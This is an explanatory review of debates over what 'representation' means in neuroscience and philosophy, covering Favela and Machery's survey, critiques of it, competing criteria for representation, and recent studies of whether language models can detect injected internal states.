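Someone can use a word competently without being able to define it, so Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, described fictional experiments and asked researchers whether certain words fitted the results. They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to academics in the United States, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was completed by 736 people. After excluding some of them, such as those who could not say what the study had been about, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. At most about one in twenty of the people they emailed took part, so researchers with a prior interest in the topic may be over-represented.

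Each participant considered four studies in random order. In a typical study, volunteers looked at faces and houses while scientists recorded activity in the fusiform face area. The participant saw pictures of the set-up and the data, then rated six descriptions on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The descriptions were that the brain activity responded to the stimulus, processed it, carried information about it, represented it, was about it, or identified it.

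In three of the studies, Favela and Machery randomly gave each participant one of two versions that differed in one detail. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they found if the detail had no effect. They required p to be below 0.005 and treated values between 0.005 and 0.05 as only suggestive.

| Detail that varied | Effect on all six descriptions together | Effect on "represents" |
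|---|---|---|
| Recording from a single neuron, or from the whole area | Not significant (p = 0.06) | No sign of one among neuroscientists or psychologists |
| Area responds only to faces, or to faces and houses | Clear (p < 0.001) | Clear for psychologists (p < 0.001), not significant for neuroscientists (p = 0.059) |
| Area's response merely correlates with the stimulus, or also has a function in a wider network | Suggestive but very small (p = 0.009) | None found |

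Evidence that the brain uses the response therefore did not make participants more willing to say that the response represents the stimulus. This may not mean that researchers apply the word to states without requiring causal efficacy, because the evidence was only a short description and two figures linking the area to a larger network. A neuroscientist who wanted proof of use would probably look for something more like the experiments that stimulated or silenced MT.

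Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, objects that the third study tested function only in the sense of what a part contributes to a larger system, not in the evolutionary sense on which most teleosemantic theories rely. Baker proposes further versions of the study, in which the response belongs either to a small network found in one species or to a large, evolutionarily old one. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery agree that mentioning evolution might reveal more about how people apply the word, and leave this to future experiments.

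The effect of specificity may be larger than the paper reports. The paper gives the effect on "represents" as 0.3 standard deviations for psychologists and 0.1 for neuroscientists, but its test statistics, 5.7 and 1.9, would correspond to about 0.9 and 0.3 if each discipline was split evenly between the two versions. In that case, whether the area also responded to houses would have mattered a good deal to psychologists and might have mattered somewhat to neuroscientists.

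The choice of description made more difference than any of these details, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in answers in each of the three studies. Neuroscientists and psychologists were comfortable saying that the brain activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. Their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree" for "represents", "is about" and "identifies". These answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting between firm believers and firm sceptics. Discipline explained no more than 0.3 per cent of the variation. Yet when Favela and Machery asked outright whether cognition involves representations, a large majority in all three disciplines said yes.

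The fourth study had only one version, in which a brain area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to call this a misrepresentation. But neuroscientists and psychologists leaned towards disagreeing with descriptions of the response as an error, while philosophers were less reluctant to accept them.

### What the answers say about the concept

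Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is both unclear and confused. They call it unclear because researchers who describe something as a representation commit themselves to very little about its scale, its relation to the stimulus or its function. They call it confused because researchers use the same word for natural signs, such as smoke or tree rings, and for representations, which differ from natural signs in that they can be wrong.

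The results support the first charge better than the second. People who are unsure whether a response represents anything have good reason not to say that it *misrepresents* something. In the comments on Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences”*, a reader suggested another, simpler explanation for their reluctance, which is that scientists might want to know much more about a brain area before attributing a mistake to it. Machery agreed that the data could not rule this out, but he thought the fusiform face area's well-known role in processing faces counted against it.

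*The Untenable Status Quo* (Favela and Machery, 2022), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, argued that scientists should either reform the concept of representation or stop using it. The 2023 paper keeps both options open but says that the concept needs to become more precise, and it illustrates the harm that imprecision can do with a dispute about brain scans. When people use a concept, scans sometimes show activity in areas that deal with movement and perception. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concept, while others call it incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can resolve this dispute without saying more exactly what would make the activity a representation.

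By 2024 Favela and Machery had added a third option, which is to accept the imprecision. Biologists in different fields have long used "gene" in somewhat different ways, and a looser word may help them talk to one another. Favela and Machery had also come to doubt the other two remedies, because neuroscientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and the word "representation" is so common that getting rid of it may be impractical.

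### Does the survey measure the right thing?

Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts that scientists are unsure which brain activity counts as a representation, but denies that this is a reason to reform or abandon the concept. It would be a reason only if everything the concept contributes to science depended on sorting brain activity into representations and everything else. Misinformation researchers borrow models from the study of viruses, and traffic engineers borrow equations from fluid mechanics. Surveying those engineers about whether traffic *is* a fluid would reveal nothing about how useful the equations are.

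*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) renews this criticism and proposes a different kind of experiment. Researchers could prompt one group of scientists to think about a system using a particular concept and another group to think about it differently, then compare how well the groups perform a scientific task. In 2010, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo ran a similar experiment with lay people, which did not require deciding what counts as a function. Participants who had read about what the parts of a simple system were for judged causes differently from those who had read about its mechanism.

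Richmond is right that a concept can be useful without a clear boundary, so the survey alone is not a good reason to drop the word. But the comparison with traffic is limited, because engineers know that they are borrowing from another field, whereas a neuroscientist who writes that an area represents faces usually seems to be reporting a discovery about that area. In the dispute over movement areas and concepts, the two sides disagree about whether the activity counts as a representation at all.

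In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the imprecision on other grounds. They argue that neuroscientists want representations to help explain abilities such as perception and memory, but do not yet know what a successful explanation will look like. Cells in the retina respond to pressure on the eye as well as to light, which is why pressing on a closed eye produces flashes. Scientists still say these cells represent light, because light is what matters for explaining vision. When nobody yet knows which features matter, a strict definition could rule out the right answer. This is a good reason to tolerate some vagueness, but researchers who can say which sense they intend should still do so.

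In *Where did real representations go*, the neuroscientist John Krakauer objects to any tolerance of how neuroscientists use the word, calling it "a sad fate" for such a deep and important concept. He explained why in a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*. Krakauer regards mental representation as a remarkable human capacity that diseases such as Alzheimer's selectively destroy, and thinks that neuroscientists took over the word for something unrelated, the information that cells carry about stimuli. The philosopher Rosa Cao was happy for neuroscientists to keep using it, provided that nobody confuses the two senses and claims to have explained the mind. Machery replied that neuroscientists do keep the two senses apart. Favela still preferred to get rid of the word.

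Some of this disagreement may not show up in answers to the survey's question about whether cognition involves representations. In a comment on the 2024 summary, Inman Harvey pointed out that one person might say yes because representations explain cognition, and another because a theory of cognition has to explain them. Harvey also noted that the sample did not obviously include anyone from artificial intelligence. Machery accepted that the narrow sample was a limitation and said it had been very hard to get scientists to take part. Vilarroya's respondents all came from neuroscience, so neither survey is a guide to what people who study artificial networks mean by the word.

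Even a larger and better survey could establish only how researchers use the word, not which criterion is right. If every neuroscientist agreed that any reliable correlation is enough, saying that a region of the mouse brain represents reward would be no more informative, since nearly all regions respond to reward. If they all required causal efficacy instead, a decoding study would still have found something real about the format of the information, whatever they called it.

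### Thinking at one level and publishing at another

Baker, Cao, Richmond and colleagues devised three levels of representation: information, usability and use. At the 2024 conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, Baker and colleagues explained these levels to visitors to their poster and asked each visitor to put a sticker on a grid. One axis showed the level at which the visitor thinks about representations, and the other showed the level at which the visitor uses the term in published work. The colour of the sticker showed the visitor's field.

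The answers varied widely. Some visitors thought about representations in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and some thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information. Nobody reported using a more demanding sense of the word in their publications than in their own thinking. This may be because many researchers suspect that the brain uses the activity they record but have only recordings or decoders as evidence.

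Baker and colleagues call the poll informal and preliminary, and say it reflects a particular audience. The sample was small, and the visitors had just heard the framework from the people who invented it. They may also have been reluctant to place themselves on the other side of the grid, since saying that they publish at a higher level than they think could look like admitting to exaggeration. The visitors' papers might give a different impression. Baker and colleagues observe that when a study has shown only a correlation, calling the activity a representation often implies that later areas use the information. Comparing the visitors' stickers with their publications would have been a better test.

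## Which criterion serves which kind of research

Evidence that meets a weaker criterion than a researcher believes is a problem only if the research question requires the stronger one. In the experiments with moving dots, activity in LIP predicts the monkey's choice better than activity in MT does, but stimulating or silencing MT changes the choice far more. Recording from LIP is therefore better for predicting the monkey's answer, despite LIP's weaker effects in the causal tests, while stimulating MT is better for changing it.

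### Codes and what they cost

Many questions about codes can be answered using responsiveness alone. One example is the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that a sensory system conveys information about its usual surroundings as efficiently as it can. Baker, Lansdell and Kording mention a line of research that applies this hypothesis to V1, with energy saving as a possible reason for the efficiency.

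Suppose an animal sees one of four pictures, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a cell fires 0, 1, 2 or 3 times depending on the picture. If the most common picture gets no impulses and the rarer ones get 1, 2 and 3, the cell fires 0.875 times per picture on average. If the order is reversed, it fires 2.125 times. Both codes carry 1.75 bits about the picture, but the first uses less than half the impulses. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the rest of the brain does with the impulses.

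Baker and colleagues discuss efficiency under their second level, as a kind of usefulness, because saving energy helps an animal survive. They add that researchers often study efficiency separately from any such goal, and the calculation above requires only a correlation and a measure of energy use.

In machine learning, many researchers count any state that varies with the input as a representation of it. They can then ask which representations are best without first arguing about which states qualify. One proposal, the information bottleneck, is that the best state r for predicting y from an input x keeps everything relevant to y and nothing else:

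I(r; y) = I(x; y), with I(x; r) as small as possible

Suppose pictures of apples vary independently in ripeness and colour, one bit each, and a network has to report ripeness. A state that copies both features is enough for the task but carries two bits about the picture. A state that holds only ripeness does equally well with one bit. A state that holds only colour also carries one bit, but it doesn't help with the task. All three represent the picture in the weak sense, but the principle ranks them.

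A correlation doesn't settle what a state represents, though. A V1 cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one may correlate with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a small element of a texture. The correlation also doesn't show what the cell is for. Baker, Lansdell and Kording list three views of V1's purpose in the literature: to produce efficient codes, to help recognize objects, and to help establish how certain the animal can be. Tuning curves alone are unlikely to settle which view is right, because a cell could have much the same curve under all three.

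### How a system could work

Transformation suits what philosophers call "how-possibly" explanations, which describe a way in which a system could do something. Researchers can decode whether a person is looking at a face from scans of the fusiform face area, but they can decode the face's identity more easily from a region further forward. This suggests a sequence in which one area detects a face, the next recognises a friend, and motor areas make the person wave, though the brain may do it another way. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers can propose such a sequence before knowing how the areas interact.

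For an engineer, it is often enough that the information in a network could be used. Transfer learning adapts a network trained for one task to another. The network in the earlier example was trained only to categorise pictures, but its middle layers held an object's pose in a linear format. Someone building a robot that grasps objects could start from those layers. It doesn't matter whether the original network used the pose, because the new layers will use it.

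Brain-computer interfaces, which record neural activity and convert it into commands for a device such as a robotic arm, look like a similar case. According to Baker and colleagues, an ideal signal might be activity that correlates with an intended movement but drives no muscle, since the user could then move the device without also moving their body.

Experiments on macaques complicate this. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor with the activity of cells in their motor cortex, then changed the rule that converted this activity into cursor movement. The monkeys learned a new rule within hours if it relied on patterns of joint activity they already produced, but did much worse if it required new patterns.

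Suppose two cells' firing rates, r₁ and r₂, always rise and fall together. If the cursor's speed depends on r₁ + r₂, the monkey can use the full range of speeds immediately. If it depends on r₁ − r₂, the cursor hardly moves until the monkey learns to fire one cell without the other. Both rules are weighted sums, so they are equally simple for a linear decoder. They differ in whether the monkey can already produce the firing patterns they require, and an experimenter who only decodes its ordinary activity does not test that.

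Baker and colleagues suggest that the familiar patterns are familiar because they already have important effects downstream, which would make actual use relevant to interface design. That is possible, but cells can also fire together because they share inputs, whatever their effects. In either case, an engineer has to find out which patterns the animal can produce.

### How behaviour comes about

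To explain how a system produces its behaviour, or to change that behaviour, researchers need evidence of causal efficacy. Baker and colleagues cite a demanding version of this standard, from Parker and Newsome, for calling neural activity a perceptual representation: manipulating the activity should change what the animal perceives, as judged by its reports, and preventing it should impair perception.

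An experimenter can sometimes learn which features a system uses without manipulating its internal states. For example, cardboard cut-outs fool frogs, so the frogs' prey detection presumably relies only on features that the cut-outs share with real worms. This inference fails if frogs process cut-outs and real worms by different mechanisms. Even if it holds, it doesn't show which cells carry those features.

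A strict causal criterion works less well for states that matter only later. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing its meaning. At first, the memory doesn't help the person understand or answer anyone. As the person learns the language, the same memory begins to guide replies that fit the phrase's meaning. Baker and colleagues conclude that their second level is better for studying this kind of learning, because it covers states that are useful before they influence behaviour.

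The example is a weaker objection to the causal criterion than it seems. The person can recite the phrase from the start, so the memory has effects, and even a strict criterion allows it to represent a sequence of sounds. It is not obvious that the memory also represents the phrase's *meaning* before the person knows any of the language, because the person cannot yet use it to recover that meaning.

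Researchers could also wait and test the memory's effects later. If people who had memorised some phrases later learned the language faster, and disrupting those memories removed the advantage, the memories would have had a delayed effect. The example is therefore a good argument against testing only immediate behaviour, but not against causal efficacy in general. Still, a researcher who wants to describe the memory today can measure its contents but not an effect that hasn't happened yet.

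### Reading a language model and editing it

To predict what a language model will do, researchers can use any internal state that varies with the behaviour, even if the state does not cause it. The correlation only has to hold for the inputs the model will receive. A correlation found under some conditions can fail under others. For example, heart rate may be a good sign of anxiety in people at their desks but a poor one in people climbing stairs. Researchers can check for this by testing the correlation under more conditions, which requires no intervention.

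Changing the behaviour also requires that the state affect what later layers do, and that the edit produce the intended effect without spoiling much else. As the ablation experiments showed, removing a feature that a probe relies on may have little effect on the model's behaviour. But an editor does not always need to know what a state represents. A developer who finds that subtracting some direction reliably stops a model from being rude has a useful edit, whether the direction represents rudeness, anger or a certain style of writing.

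### Can a language model introspect?

Much of a 2026 dispute about whether language models can detect and report their own internal states depends on the choice of criterion. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several of Anthropic's Claude models. To find the direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on an example and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the direction to its activations on some trials, and asked what it noticed. When the direction was added at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it.

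Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

1. The model's description of its state is accurate.
2. The description depends causally on that state.
3. The dependence is internal, so the model does not simply infer its state from what it has already written.
4. The description comes from a *metacognitive representation*, a state that represents another of the model's own states.

The fourth condition is meant to exclude cases like this. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates units that make it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would anyway, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The answer is true, but the model had not registered anything about its own state before it finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, because a tendency to say "love" would not by itself make it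 answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that in Lindsey's experiments, "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they did not alter the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They could not test Lindsey's models in this way, so they used openly available ones.

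Two of these, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected injections with few false alarms when the only alternative was an ordinary trial. But they also often reported an injection after the strange prompt. When Singh and colleagues let them name the prompt as the cause instead, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from strange prompts. Llama tended to report an injection, and Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. This is the disjunction problem again, because the reports seem to track "an injection or a strange prompt", which a test without strange prompts cannot show.

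Singh and colleagues also question whether better detection would be enough. A circuit could make the model output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. These reports could be accurate and depend on the internal state, yet the circuit might be no different in kind from one that detects commas. They compare this to Ramsey's job-description challenge, because calling the circuit a monitor has to explain something extra. They say better evidence would be a state that responds to many relevant kinds of abnormality, that later processing uses as information about the model's own processing (such as to express less confidence), and that experimenters can separate from cues such as the size of the activations.

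Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that addresses some of these objections. They showed three smaller models a prompt with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". For concepts they had selected as easy to locate, the models identified the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. Without an injection, the models answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials.

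Injecting random directions of the same size brought accuracy below chance, so the models were not simply detecting large activations. The models also did not reliably point to the concept's name when it appeared in the list without an injection. That partly answers Singh and colleagues, although one odd word is a much milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

Zou and colleagues found that the models' middle-layer states already differed depending on whether the model was about to name a word or say "none". That difference is enough to predict the answer, but to find out what controlled it, they had to replace the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. A group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which word it named. When the two groups'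 outputs came from injections at different words, the models named the word matching the later heads' outputs in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the word matching the earlier heads' outputs in 3 to 5 per cent.

Zou and colleagues deny that detecting an anomaly is an *alternative* to introspection. They say the model has introspected if the anomaly is inside the model, and the report depends on it internally and is not a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues would still ask whether any state in the model represents another state as a state.

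| Standard | What it requires | What the experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The report varies with the injection | Met in several models, though some reports also follow strange prompts |
| Causal efficacy | The injected change produces the report from inside the model | Met, since the text stayed the same |
| Transformation | Later layers rework the change before it becomes an answer | Good evidence in Zou and colleagues' task |
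| Singh and colleagues' standard | A state represents another state of the model as such | Not shown |

Most of the disagreement is about the last row. Singh and colleagues object that a phrase like "introspective awareness" encourages readers to think Lindsey met this standard, though they do not say that Lindsey claimed to have met it. The results also matter for much more modest aims. A developer who wanted a model to raise an alarm when someone tampered with it would care a great deal if any strange prompt set it off, but would not care whether the alarm was metacognitive.

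Even responsiveness is harder to establish than it looks. In another type of experiment, researchers derive labels from a model's activations and ask the model to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a linear probe predicted such labels as well as the model did, although the probe had access only to the individual words before the model had processed them in context. The model could have been responding only to the text, so its success was not evidence that it had access to its own states.

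### One demanding concept or several

Baker, Lansdell and Kording would call very little of this research a demonstration of representation. Their 2021 paper requires correlation, a causal role, exclusivity (the behaviour fails without the state) and a purpose. The version published in 2022, *Three Aspects of Representation in Neuroscience*, keeps all but exclusivity as its main conditions.

They argue that the conditions depend on one another. Neural states correlate with many things, so a correlation matters only if the animal uses it. A state can affect how an animal behaves around predators and still be a relay that represents nothing in particular. If a state has no purpose, there is no reason to say that it ought to match one thing rather than another that would usually work as well.

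The purpose can come from the past, as in the theories of Dretske and Millikan, or from the goals towards which the animal's behaviour now adjusts as conditions change. The two approaches largely agree for a worm that follows a chemical gradient, but the animal's goals can be unclear when its behaviour is complex. Baker, Lansdell and Kording admit that the evidence needed to establish a purpose may be unavailable.

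The exclusivity condition causes the most trouble. If either of two groups of cells is enough to make an animal flee, they say, it is hard to argue that each is *the* representation of the predator. Neither group would then qualify, simply because the brain has a backup. The two groups could be treated as one representation with two parts, but then a researcher who has found one part has to search the rest of the nervous system before naming the representation. They think whole-brain imaging makes this search feasible in small animals such as zebrafish larvae.

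Baker and colleagues (2026) take the pluralist view that different projects need different concepts of representation, and they ask researchers to say which one they mean. An earlier paper with the same first author, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), accepts that correlational studies are valuable but asks researchers to describe the results as correlations. In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. Under both, a researcher who has a successful decoder but has done no intervention should not imply that the brain uses the decoded information.

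The demanding and pluralist views differ over the unqualified use of "represents". On the demanding view, "this area represents faces" is a strong claim that most studies fail to support. On the pluralist view, the claim is incomplete until the researcher specifies the sense. The demanding view better guards against misreading, since many readers will assume the strongest meaning. The pluralist view lets machine-learning researchers, who use the weak sense all the time, keep the word.

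### What the concept does for science

Some philosophers start from how scientists use the concept. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes four notions: a person's thoughts and experiences, patterns of activity that vary with something of interest, signals that play a particular role for a user, and general schemes that map contents to physical states. Cao finds several of them in a single textbook passage on vision. The notions also play different roles in explanation. Neuroscience has to explain a person's ability to think about absent things, and it might use a signal that stands for an object's position as part of an explanation.

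Cao also asks why anyone needs representations, since one could in principle describe the brain in purely physical terms, as one set of impulses leading to another. One possible answer is that representations connect facts about wiring with facts about behaviour. Another is that they are shorthand for complicated physical states.

Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* develops an answer of the first kind. An engineer who thinks of voltages as 1s and 0s can use logic to predict what a circuit will do. Someone who found an unknown computer on a beach could work in reverse, trying out logical functions as models of its parts. Richmond argues that neuroscientists treat the brain this way, except that they take their models from the animal's surroundings, so that "the environment models the brain".

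Take a mouse that returns straight home after a winding search for food. If its movements were d₁, d₂ and so on, each with a distance and a direction, the way home is

h = −(d₁ + d₂ + …)

If a mouse walks three metres east and four metres north, its home is three metres west and four metres south, or five metres away in a straight line. This is geometry, but if the mouse reliably gets home, the same formula also describes what its brain achieves. That gives researchers a reason to look for cells that track distance and direction, and for a process that adds them up. For Richmond, saying that the cells represent distance and direction means adopting this strategy, which requires no definition of representation.

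Richmond treats misrepresentation similarly. A neuroscientist can call a response to a power socket a misrepresentation when it departs from the model of face recognition, just as a mineralogist calls a crystal imperfect when it departs from the ideal structure. The neuroscientist models such errors too if they reveal something about the mechanism, and can reasonably set them aside if they don't.

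As Richmond says, this would not work as a definition, because one person's hippocampus is an excellent model of another's without representing it. But it is persuasive as an account of scientific practice, and it is less permissive than it first appears, because Richmond measures success by the accuracy of the resulting causal models. A state that researchers could decode but that had no effects would have no place in an accurate model of how the mouse gets home. So for explaining behaviour, Richmond's approach ends up requiring something like causal efficacy.

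Hacohen (2022), in *What are neural representations?*, reaches a related position but still defines representation. On his definition, a state represents something if it has the function of tracking it, and that function depends on which of the system's capacities the scientist is explaining. The same state can therefore represent different things in different explanations without contradiction.

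### Which disagreements survive

If the pluralist view is right, some disputes should disappear once people say what they mean by "represents". One example is the dispute over whether nearly every region of the mouse brain represents reward. A researcher can be right that a decoder can recover reward from activity in nearly every region, and a critic can also be right to deny that nearly every region uses that information.

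Pluralism dissolves disputes most fully when a state has more than one user. Baker and colleagues mention that electrical activity recorded from the scalp could serve as a password, because the pattern is unique to each person. The activity may represent a thought to the brain and an identity to the security system. We don't need to choose between these interpretations, because the brain and the security system use the activity differently.

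Other disputes remain even when researchers agree on a definition. Those who use "represents" only for states that affect behaviour can still disagree about whether LIP contributes to decisions about motion, because the inactivation experiments gave different results. At one time it was also unclear whether place cells represent where an animal is or where it intends to turn. As Richmond explains, the activity correlated with the intended direction only because the animals moved to one side as they prepared to turn. This was a discovery about the animals' movements, which researchers could not have made by choosing a different definition of representation.

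Richmond gives the motor cortex as a current example. Some researchers model its cells as tuned to features of the body and the environment. Others model the whole population as a system that generates movement commands by passing through a sequence of states, much as a swinging pendulum does. The two sides disagree about which models are more accurate and predict more. If pluralists told them that each side simply had its own concept of representation, that would obscure a good scientific question.

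Pluralism also sometimes relabels an old disagreement without resolving it. Two researchers may both work at the second level and still disagree about which task or decoder is appropriate, because that level leaves the choice open. Richmond is more hopeful that there are grounds for choosing. One description of the task can be better than another if it fits the rest of the animal's behaviour more closely and has to set aside fewer exceptions. These criteria will often favour one description, though perhaps not for the frog, whose signal fits both "food" and "small dark moving thing" well.

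Finally, some people want a theory of representation to explain what it is to have a mind. Baker and colleagues accept that a system could have representations at all three levels without understanding anything, and that people with blindsight have unconscious visual representations that guide their actions. So two people could agree about every internal state of a language model, and about which level each state belongs to, and still disagree about whether the model understands what it writes.
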